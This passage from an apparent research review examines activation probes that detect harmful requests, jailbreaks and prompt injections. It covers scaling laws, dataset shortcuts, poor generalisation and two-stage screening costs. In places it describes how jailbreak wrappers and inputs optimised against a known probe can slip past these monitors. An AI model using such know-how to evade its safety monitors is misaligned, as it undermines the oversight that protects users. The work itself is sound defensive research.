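Wu and Wei built harder datasets and used them to measure how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the language model and the number of labels. They trained both a linear probe on the last token at one layer and an all-layer probe like Anthropic's. They used 20 base models from five families, with ten training-set sizes from 32 labels to a million, and ran each combination three times.

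Their six datasets consist of pairs of nearly identical texts. They cover truth, harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, sycophancy and policy violations. In each sycophancy pair, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, which is true in one version and false in the other. Each policy pair shows the same content with two different rules, only one of which it breaks.

Some labels are debatable. An automatic check flagged about 5% of the harmful-request pairs, mostly because the harmful version seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs.

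#### The two laws

Both laws describe a probe's error, 1 − AUROC. The first gives the floor, meaning the lowest error a probe reaches with plenty of labels:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the language model's size in billions of parameters. For the all-layer probe on truth in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86.

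The second law describes how the error approaches this floor as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that is still left to close. It is 1 with no labels and falls to one half when the number of labels, D, equals B/√N, where N is the model's size. For truth in Qwen2.5, the constant B is 3,427. Larger models need fewer labels to close half the gap because D is multiplied by √N.

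#### A worked prediction

Take Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14.77 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels:

floor: 0.147 × 14.77^(−0.216) = 0.082

distance remaining: 3,427 / (3,427 + 10,000 × 3.843) = 0.082

predicted error: 0.082 + (0.5 − 0.082) × 0.082 = 0.116

The first two results match by coincidence. The predicted AUROC of 0.884 agrees with the measurements, in which the probe reached 0.85 with about 3,700 labels and 0.90 with about 17,000. For the smallest model in the family, with 0.49 billion parameters, the same formula predicts an AUROC of only 0.72 from 10,000 labels.

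#### How many labels each task needs

The constants vary greatly between tasks. The table gives them for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, along with the measured number of labels the probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on two of the models.

| Task | A | α | B | Labels needed, 7B model | Labels needed, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 3,000 | 780 |
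| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | not reached | 2,900 |
| Policy violations | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Prompt injections | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | not reached | 20,000 |

On the 72B model, the probe needed about 170 times as many labels to recognise harmful requests inside jailbreaks as to recognise them in plain form. On the 7B model, a million labels were not enough to reach 0.90 on jailbreaks.

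The number of labels a probe needs also depends on how similar the safe and unsafe prompts are. The all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B needed about 560,000 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on plain harmful requests. On the chat version of the same model, Sawtell and colleagues needed 15 examples to reach an F1 of 0.87. The metrics and probes differ, but such a large gap is mostly due to how difficult the data is to classify.

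#### How far to trust the laws

The second law fits some tasks poorly. It predicts an error of 0.076 for harmful requests on the 7B model with 330 labels, but the measured error was about 0.15. On harmful requests and prompt injections, the error falls more gradually than the law predicts. Adding another constant to control the curve's steepness reduces the typical gap between predicted and measured error from 0.040 to 0.012 on harmful requests and from 0.045 to 0.015 on injections. Wu and Wei already use this constant for the last-token probe.

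The constants also vary between model families. On truth, doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. A builder therefore needs results from several smaller models in the same family. With at least three, the first law predicted the next model's floor to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models.

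Most detectors run on chat models, and constants fitted to base models don't hold for them. When Wu and Wei applied the last-token law for the base Qwen2.5 models to the chat versions, it overestimated the error every time, by 0.084 on average. Fitting the law to the chat versions lowered B from 281 to 16, so these probes need far fewer labels to get halfway to their error floor.

#### One layer against all layers

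The last-token probe needs far fewer labels than the all-layer probe to get close to its floor. The table shows how many labels each probe needs on the truth task to get halfway from guessing to its own floor.

| Qwen2.5 model | Weights, last token | Weights, all layers | Labels to halfway, last token | Labels to halfway, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 896 | 21,504 | 1,788 | 8,177 |
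| 7 billion | 3,584 | 100,352 | 99 | 2,132 |
| 32 billion | 5,120 | 327,680 | 63 | 1,356 |
| 72 billion | 8,192 | 655,360 | 15 | 243 |

The all-layer probe overtakes it only with 10,000 labels or more. With a million labels, the all-layer probe leads by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. Reading every token at every layer therefore helps very little on this task when the model is large.

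Builders can estimate the crossover before training either probe on a new model. Based on results from the five smaller Qwen2.5 models, the laws predicted that the two probes would perform equally well at 9,300 labels on the 32B model, and the measured crossover was 9,100. Using the laws to choose a probe gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of a random sample of cases across all six tasks. Always switching probes at 10,000 labels did so in 68% of cases, and always choosing the all-layer probe did so in 61%.

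Larger models usually have more layers, but the all-layer probe improves with model size even when the number of layers stays the same. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Over the six tasks, the larger model in each pair had about 30% less error on average, which matches the drop that the first law predicts from size alone. Bigger models must therefore make these distinctions easier to read in some way other than by having more layers.

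### Does an MLP help?

Wu and Wei replaced the linear part of the last-token probe with an MLP and trained it on a million truth labels. With 256 hidden units, the MLP changed AUROC by −0.001 on average over 13 base models, with a spread of 0.011 between models. The average change was −0.004 with 64 units and −0.003 with 16. If a curved boundary worked better, a million labels should have been enough for the MLP to learn one.

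Another probe compressed the hidden state to a few numbers and then combined them into a score, with no nonlinear step in between. It performed almost the same as the linear probe, but it is also linear, so the result is not evidence about MLPs.

A linear probe can detect several kinds of harm at once, so a varied set of attacks doesn't necessarily require an MLP. Jiao and Anderson found that harmful content and unsafe tool use lie along almost unrelated directions in hidden states. Their linear probe handled both by giving weight to different numbers in those states. Twenty-three numbers supplied half of its response to unsafe tool use but only 11% of its response to harmful content.

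An MLP is more useful than a linear probe when two features matter only in combination. For example, an instruction from the user is harmless, and so is an e-mail that contains only information, but an instruction inside an e-mail may be an attack. A linear probe can't detect this combination if the hidden state only represents the two features separately. It can if the language model has already combined them into a separate direction, which may explain why linear probes do so well on prompt injections.

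Results for other detectors are mixed. AlignTree's curved boundaries helped greatly on a small Qwen model but not on Gemma. Wu and Wei tested MLPs only on the truth task and with only one layer, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit on jailbreaks or on several joined layers.

### Why the findings differ

#### The number of labels

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of labelled examples. An all-layer probe has many more weights to learn, so it overfits a small training set more easily. Cunningham and colleagues had so much training data that using more than a quarter of it brought no improvement, and Wu and Wei's all-layer probe also did best with many labels.

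However, the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. The all-layer probe on the 72B model has 30 times as many weights as the one on the smallest model, but it needs only 1/34 as many labels to get halfway to its floor. How clearly the language model separates the two classes matters more here than the probe's size.

#### Adjacent and distant layers

The benefit of an extra layer depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose three layers each give an AUROC of 0.94, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Averaging the three scores increases the gap between the classes, relative to that spread, by a factor of:

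√(3 / (1 + 2ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' scores within a class. If the layers are adjacent and ρ is 0.95, the gap grows by less than 2% and AUROC rises only to 0.943. If they are far apart and ρ is 0.5, the gap grows by 22% and AUROC rises to 0.972. These correlations are invented, but they show why joining three distant layers can help more than joining three adjacent ones. When the gain is only 0.003, the errors from fitting three times as many weights could easily make the joined probe worse than a probe on one layer.

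#### Regularisation

Wu and Wei also regularised the two probes differently to limit overfitting. They chose among eight penalties spanning a ten-million-fold range for the last-token probe, but only between no penalty and two small ones for the all-layer probe. They also trained the all-layer probe for at least 12,000 steps, even with only 32 labels. Regularising it more strongly might have reduced the last-token probe's early lead.

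#### Several changes at once

Wu and Wei's all-layer probe also reads every token and takes the highest averaged score in the text as its final score. Its advantage with many labels could come from the extra tokens, which also helped when they tested learned token weights on a single layer.

Comparisons that change fewer things at once tend to find smaller gains over the best single layer. HERALD gained 0.8 points of F1, and the weighted linear scores in Geometry-Lite's tests gained 0.013 in AUROC on familiar benchmarks and 0.047 on new ones.

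### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would train both a linear probe and an MLP on each of four inputs: the best single layer, that layer joined with its two neighbours, three layers spread across the model, and all layers. Every detector would use the same prompts, labels and last-token position. The builder would choose the best layer on validation data and search the same wide range of regularization penalties for each input. The results would show whether an MLP becomes more useful when it can combine layers.

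The test would also need a control for averaging, such as the average of several probes trained on the same layer with different samples of the data. If averaging those probes helped as much as joining layers, the extra layers would not explain the gain. Running every comparison with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels would show where the ranking changes.

The test should compare recall at a strict threshold on datasets left out of training, and it takes a large test set to detect small differences in recall. With 1,000 unsafe prompts, a recall of about 36% has a standard error of 1.5 points. In Geometry-Lite's tests, the weighted scores had 4.4 points higher recall than the best single layer at a 1% false positive rate. That is only about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent measurements with 1,000 unsafe prompts each. Testing both detectors on the same prompts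 would make the comparison more precise, because they would miss many of the same ones.

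## Do these classifiers recognise harm, or the wording of their training data?

A probe learns whatever separates the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. In many public datasets, wording, format and topic separate them about as well as harm does. A probe can therefore score 99% on familiar data and still miss most of the unsafe prompts in a new dataset. Broader training data helps, but probes still do much worse on new datasets than on familiar ones.

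### The gap between recognition and refusal

Hidden states can contain signs of a harmful request even when the model answers it. Liu and colleagues, who built Sentinel, disguised harmful prompts with wrappers such as role-play instructions. The wrappers cut the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of probes on middle layers by only 6%. They conclude that jailbreaks often succeed because the model fails to act on a signal in its hidden states.

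This result doesn't prove that the probes recognise harm, though it is encouraging for anyone building a detector. A wrapper adds text around a request but leaves most of the request's words in place. The probes were trained on sexually explicit image descriptions and harmless scenes at home. A probe that responded only to the vocabulary of the explicit descriptions would still detect it inside a wrapper.

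Liu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving the harmful and harmless examples a similar structure. One harmful example describes three "hot redheads" having fun in a living room, and its harmless version describes three friends with red hair. But the vocabulary still differed enough for probes on Qwen3-4B to separate the two groups at the first layer.

The wrapped prompts were also all harmful, so a probe that treated role-play itself as suspicious would have kept its score, even though it would raise false alarms on ordinary role-play. Liu and colleagues say that the result doesn't mean the model understands malicious intent. Doda's last-token probes withstood wrappers less well and missed many harmful requests once they were wrapped.

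### Near-perfect on familiar data, poor on new data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues tested directly whether probes recognise harm, using seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a support vector machine on the last token's hidden state at the final layer, using one malicious dataset and one harmless one. They took at most 500 prompts from each dataset and set aside a fifth for testing.

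The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The new test sets were Dolly, which contains harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Malicious training set | Familiar prompts classified correctly | Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
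|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0.4–15% |

Larger models were no more reliable. Trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe caught 42% of AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B and 17% on Llama-3.1-70B.

A shift in scores can't fully explain this low recall. At the same threshold, the Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts, but only 1% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench.

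A likely reason is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting any harm. Such a probe would classify AdvBench prompts as safe because they are instructions, such as one to suggest ways of getting firearms illegally. It would also classify some of the many questions in Dolly as unsafe. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their later experiments also point to phrasing.

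A training set of at most 800 prompts from two sources is much narrower than a company would use, so these results show that a probe can fail this badly but don't measure how a typical probe performs.

#### The comparison with word counts

Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier on the same datasets. It counts how often each word or short phrase appears in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then combines the odds for the words in a new prompt, without using a language model. Its accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, with most results above 95%.

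A classifier can therefore separate most of these datasets by vocabulary alone, so a probe's high score on them isn't evidence that it recognises harm. But the comparison doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Testing naive Bayes on the new datasets would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the two methods fail on the same prompts.

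#### Harmless prompts with harmful phrasing

In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognises harm should classify these rewrites as safe, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them across three models, four malicious datasets and two harmless training sets.

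GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
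| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0% |

The probes usually flagged harmless content in one phrasing and passed it in another, so they depend on cues in the phrasing, which Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns. They also found that probes respond to trigger words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest.

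It's less clear that the probes ignore harm. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resemble the original words, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". This odd text may still suggest the harmful request. The rewrites may also have scored well below the originals without falling below the threshold. An AUROC comparing originals with rewrites would show whether removing the harm lowered the scores.

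The experiment also did not test paraphrased harmful prompts. It covered harmful prompts only in their original phrasing, and harmless prompts in both phrasings. If the probes caught the paraphrased harmful ones, they would be responding to harm as well as phrasing.

Every training prompt phrased like AdvBench was also harmful, so training did not penalise the probes for relying on phrasing. The results therefore reflect weaknesses in the training sets as much as in the hidden states.

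#### Other layers and classifiers

Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval missed most of AdvBench, whichever layer they used. Across three models, they caught 23% to 33% of it from the first layer, 32% to 46% from a middle layer and 34% to 43% from the last. Base and chat models gave similar results.

Changing the classifier did not solve the problem either. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units also flagged at least 70% of the harmless rewrites. The MLP did slightly better on the paraphrased rewrites, passing 90%, compared with 83% for the support vector machine.

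#### When the model is asked directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models to classify prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly as safe or unsafe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly, so they can make the distinction that the probes failed to learn.

One possible explanation is that the last token's hidden state already encodes whether the input is harmful, but the training data is too narrow for the probe to isolate that information. Another is that the model computes whether the input is harmful only when asked. The classification suffixes described earlier improve detection on new datasets, which fits either explanation. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

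### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin studied how well probes generalise when their training data is much broader. The data come from 18 public datasets and contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections in e-mails, code and tool results. The harmless ones include general questions, instructions and business e-mails.

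Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixes the datasets before splitting them, so every dataset appears in both training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out validation trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, which left 17.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets left out |
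|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that the classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt below a random safe one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Differences between models are also hard to see in cross-validation, where they all score at least 0.996.

Six of the datasets have official test sets. On all six, a probe that had trained on the rest of the dataset was more accurate than one that had not.

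| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and safe prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and safe prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions and safe prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
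| SafeGuard | Context manipulation and safe prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Some of the loss in AUROC may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, because the same score may mean different things in different probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Pooling can therefore lower AUROC even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well. But ranking within single datasets was sometimes poor too, with an AUROC of 0.655 on BIPIA compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard.

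An MLP did not generalise better than the linear probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP had a pooled AUROC of 0.841 and an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 81.8% accuracy for the linear probe. The accuracy difference comes entirely from LLMail, the e-mail injection dataset, where the MLP detected 46% of attacks and the linear probe 71%.

Fomin also left whole categories of data out of training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out. The 45% is close to the best AdvBench result in Wang and colleagues' narrower experiment, so a large and varied training set doesn't make up for missing the relevant kind of prompt. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

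*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that overlap between training and test data also inflates results for prompt-injection detectors that take text, rather than hidden states, as input.

### Dataset shortcuts

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source often reveals its label. A feature that predicts the label by identifying the source is a dataset shortcut. For example, if most e-mails in the training data come from Enron's harmless archive, a probe can learn to associate e-mail formatting with safe inputs.

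Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset each input came from. It was 89.1% accurate using the final layer's hidden states, while guessing would give 5.6%. It reached 96.6% using a sparse autoencoder's 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. These features came from the 28th of the model's 32 layers.

#### Coefficient retention

A safety probe doesn't have to use this information just because it is available. To find features whose importance depends on one dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when each dataset is left out:

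r(j) = the minimum over i of w(j, without i) / w(j)

Here w(j) is the weight of feature j in the full probe, and w(j, without i) is its weight after retraining without dataset i. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio. A retention near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the feature's weight. A retention below 0.5 marks the feature as a shortcut. The features below are invented.

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without dataset A | Without dataset B | Without dataset C | Retention |
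|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3, set to 0 |

Feature 1 is stable. Feature 2 loses almost all its weight without dataset B, so its importance came from that dataset. Feature 3's weight changes sign without dataset C, so the feature would then count as evidence for the opposite label.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on safe prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked useful without the leave-one-out test.

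A feature with low retention isn't necessarily spurious. For example, Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection, so a feature that correctly detects them would lose its weight without Mosscap and count as a shortcut. Six of Llama's shortcuts depended on Mosscap.

Removing the 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUROC on left-out datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carry similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests.

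#### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on particular datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training a network so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
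| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing safe and malicious prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero, on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

All of these changes are small compared with the losses of 17 to 25 points on four of the six datasets above. The first remedy also had inconsistent effects, raising accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowering it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin didn't tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

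The second remedy, removing the directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets also matter for detecting attacks. About 9% of the length of the safety probe's weight vector lay in those directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

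When each kind of attack comes from one or two datasets, some features that identify the dataset will inevitably also identify the attack. For example, all of InjecAgent's prompts have an instruction planted in a tool's result, which both identifies the dataset and makes the prompts attacks. A method that removes everything specific to a dataset will remove this useful evidence along with the shortcuts. More datasets for each kind of attack, with safe prompts in the same format, would make it easier to separate the evidence from the shortcuts.

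### Topic detectors and real users

A probe can also respond to topic. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of the 32 layers in Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. They tested both on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful prompts and 100 matched harmless ones. They also measured how well each probe's scores separated two collections of harmless text. A probe that detects only harm should have an AUROC near 0.5 on this second test.

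| Test | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against matched harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against the other | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 21% | 89% |
| Matched harmless prompts flagged | 7% | 26% |

The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it was largely a topic detector. The mid-layer probe's 0.933 on harmful versus harmless prompts is better evidence of sensitivity to harm, because the matching makes topic less useful as a cue. But that probe also separated the two harmless collections, scoring 0.792. Sensitivity to harm could explain part of that score if one collection had more borderline prompts than the other. It couldn't explain the early-layer probe's 0.866 on the same collections, since that probe barely detected harm.

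Sensitivity to topic makes thresholds unreliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the mid-layer probe flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 15% of OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

These prompts are deliberately difficult, but ordinary prompts cause a similar problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B with 800 safe and 800 malicious prompts. They set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from the Dolly dataset. The probe then flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. A threshold set on only 200 prompts could by chance flag up to about 9% of Dolly prompts overall, so most of the increase must come from differences between Dolly and real users' prompts.

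The mix of attacks in the training examples also matters. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed several detectors' reference examples, the detectors sometimes got better at detecting one family of jailbreaks but worse at detecting others. Adding examples of the latest attack is therefore a safe fix only if the builder retests the detector on all the others.

### Probes and guard models on unfamiliar data

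A probe can be useful without recognising harm perfectly. Fomin compared the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small text classifier for jailbreaks and injections; Llama Guard 3, Meta's larger guard model; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether the input is malicious. In each test, the probe's training data excluded the test dataset.

In each comparison, the probe's threshold gave it the same false positive rate as the alternative. Each cell shows the share of attacks that the probe caught, followed by the share that the alternative caught.

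| Alternative | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 46% / 37% | 20% / 49% | 21% / 37% | 12% / 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 64% / 97% | 56% / 29% | 60% / 27% | 54% / 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 67% / 86% | 63% / 60% | 65% / 7% | 63% / 32% |

The probe far outperforms Llama Guard 3 and the judge on indirect injections but does worse than both on plain harmful requests. At the strictest false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 beats the probe on everything except harmful requests.

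The comparison also has several weaknesses. Llama Guard 3 classifies harmful content and wasn't built to detect injections. The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. With three examples in its prompt, it caught 46% of indirect injections while flagging 3.5% of safe prompts. The probe caught 68% at a similar false positive rate, a much smaller lead than in the table. Fomin also matched the false positive rates using the test's own harmless prompts. A company would have to set the threshold in advance, and thresholds set that way often fail on new traffic.

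These results are evidence that probes learn something that transfers to new attacks. They may not be learning to recognise harm, since prompt injections can stand out simply because they are instructions inside data.

### Training data that removes the cues

Probes may learn any difference between the harmful and harmless examples in their training data, so those examples should ideally differ only in harm. Training on near-identical pairs, like those of Wu and Wei, removes many word cues. Some cues can remain in the few words that differ, so probes still need to be tested on topics absent from training.

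*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a detector trained on plain harmful prompts flagged 78% of harmless but provocative prompts placed inside a jailbreak template. Adding harmless prompts in the template to the training data cut this to zero, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt, with or without the template. In models that combine two kinds of layer, however, this fix failed at one of the two places where the researchers read the hidden states.

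The detector was trained on both harmful and harmless examples of that template, so the result doesn't show that an unfamiliar template wouldn't affect its classifications. To check this, a builder should leave some templates out of training and test each one with both harmful and harmless requests. Inputs optimised against a known probe can still evade it, so results on a fixed test set don't measure security, even when the test inputs are unlike the training data.

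## What do these classifiers cost, and how are they used in running services?

A linear probe adds almost no computation to a language model. But unsafe prompts are rare in real traffic, so most of the prompts that even a fairly accurate probe flags are harmless. Anthropic and Google therefore pair their probes with larger classifiers that recheck the flagged prompts.

### The arithmetic per token

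Each weight in a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition. A probe that reads d numbers from each of k layers therefore needs about 2kd operations per token. A language model with N parameters likewise needs about 2N operations per token, excluding the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Cunningham and colleagues use both estimates in their 2026 paper on Anthropic's classifiers. The table applies them to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8.03 billion parameters.

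| Computation | Calculation | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Linear probe, three layers | 2 × 3 × 4,096 | 24,576 |
| Linear probe, all 32 layers | 2 × 32 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| MLP with 1,024 hidden units, three layers | 2 × (12,288 × 1,024 + 1,024) | 25 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 2 × 8.03 billion | 16 billion |

The model does about 650,000 times as much arithmetic as the three-layer linear probe and 61,000 times as much as the 32-layer one. Even the MLP adds only 0.16% to the model's arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic is therefore no reason to choose one layer over several, or a linear probe over a small MLP.

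A last-token detector needs even less computation, because it runs once per prompt. For a 200-token prompt, the model performs about 3.2 trillion operations and the three-layer probe performs 24,576. A guard model with eight billion parameters would need another 3.2 trillion operations to read the same prompt.

### Costs the arithmetic leaves out

#### Storing and moving hidden states

A model normally discards most hidden states soon after using them. At two bytes per number, all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B produce 262 kilobytes of hidden states per token, so saving them all for a 10,000-token conversation would take 2.6 gigabytes. A probe that reads only the last token at three layers needs 25 kilobytes per prompt.

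Storing hidden states becomes a serious problem when a probe has to train on every token of very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues worked with prompts of up to a million tokens, and the hidden states for their full dataset didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. Moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive as training on short prompts.

Reading hidden states can also slow a service by more than the added arithmetic suggests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Beam, a model from Reflection AI that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. The probe takes about 688,000 operations per token, or 0.0015% of the model's own arithmetic. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the model's four GPUs reduced tokens produced per second by 4.8%. The median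 wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the service held back each token until the probe had scored it.

Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%. But the service then used five GPUs instead of four, so its output per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe. For a single copy of the model, sharing a GPU was more efficient.

#### Access and retraining

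Only whoever runs the model can read its hidden states. A company that uses a model through another company's interface has to rely on a guard model or another text classifier, unless the provider offers a probe.

A probe is also tied to one model. When the model changes, the builder has to collect new hidden states and often retrain the probe. Shire and Kim's results showed that the threshold has to be reset too. A guard model that reads only text can stay in place when the main model changes.

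### How false alarms limit a probe

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is unsafe. A probe with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100 unsafe prompts. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged prompts is unsafe. The table shows what would happen at lower false positive rates if recall stayed at 90%.

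| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Recall falls as the threshold gets stricter, and many probes already miss half or more of the unsafe prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The effect of these errors depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. If it refuses them all, about 10,000 harmless requests a day go unanswered. If people review them for two minutes each, the work takes 336 hours a day, which requires 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If a second classifier checks them, it has to read only about 1% of the traffic.

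### Two-stage screening

In a two-stage system, a probe screens everything and a larger classifier checks what the probe flags. The average cost is:

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute used by the two stages, and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the total much. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second classifier uses 25%, and 1% of prompts reach the second classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.01 × 25% = 0.35% of the main model's compute. Running the second classifier on every prompt would use 25%.

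The second stage also removes false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones remain. The 1% is optimistic, because the second classifier only sees safe prompts that the probe has already flagged, and these are probably harder to classify than ordinary prompts.

The second stage can't catch an unsafe prompt that the probe has passed, so the probe's threshold should be low enough to flag nearly all attacks, even if that sends several percent of traffic to the second stage. An attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low also doesn't have to evade the larger classifier.

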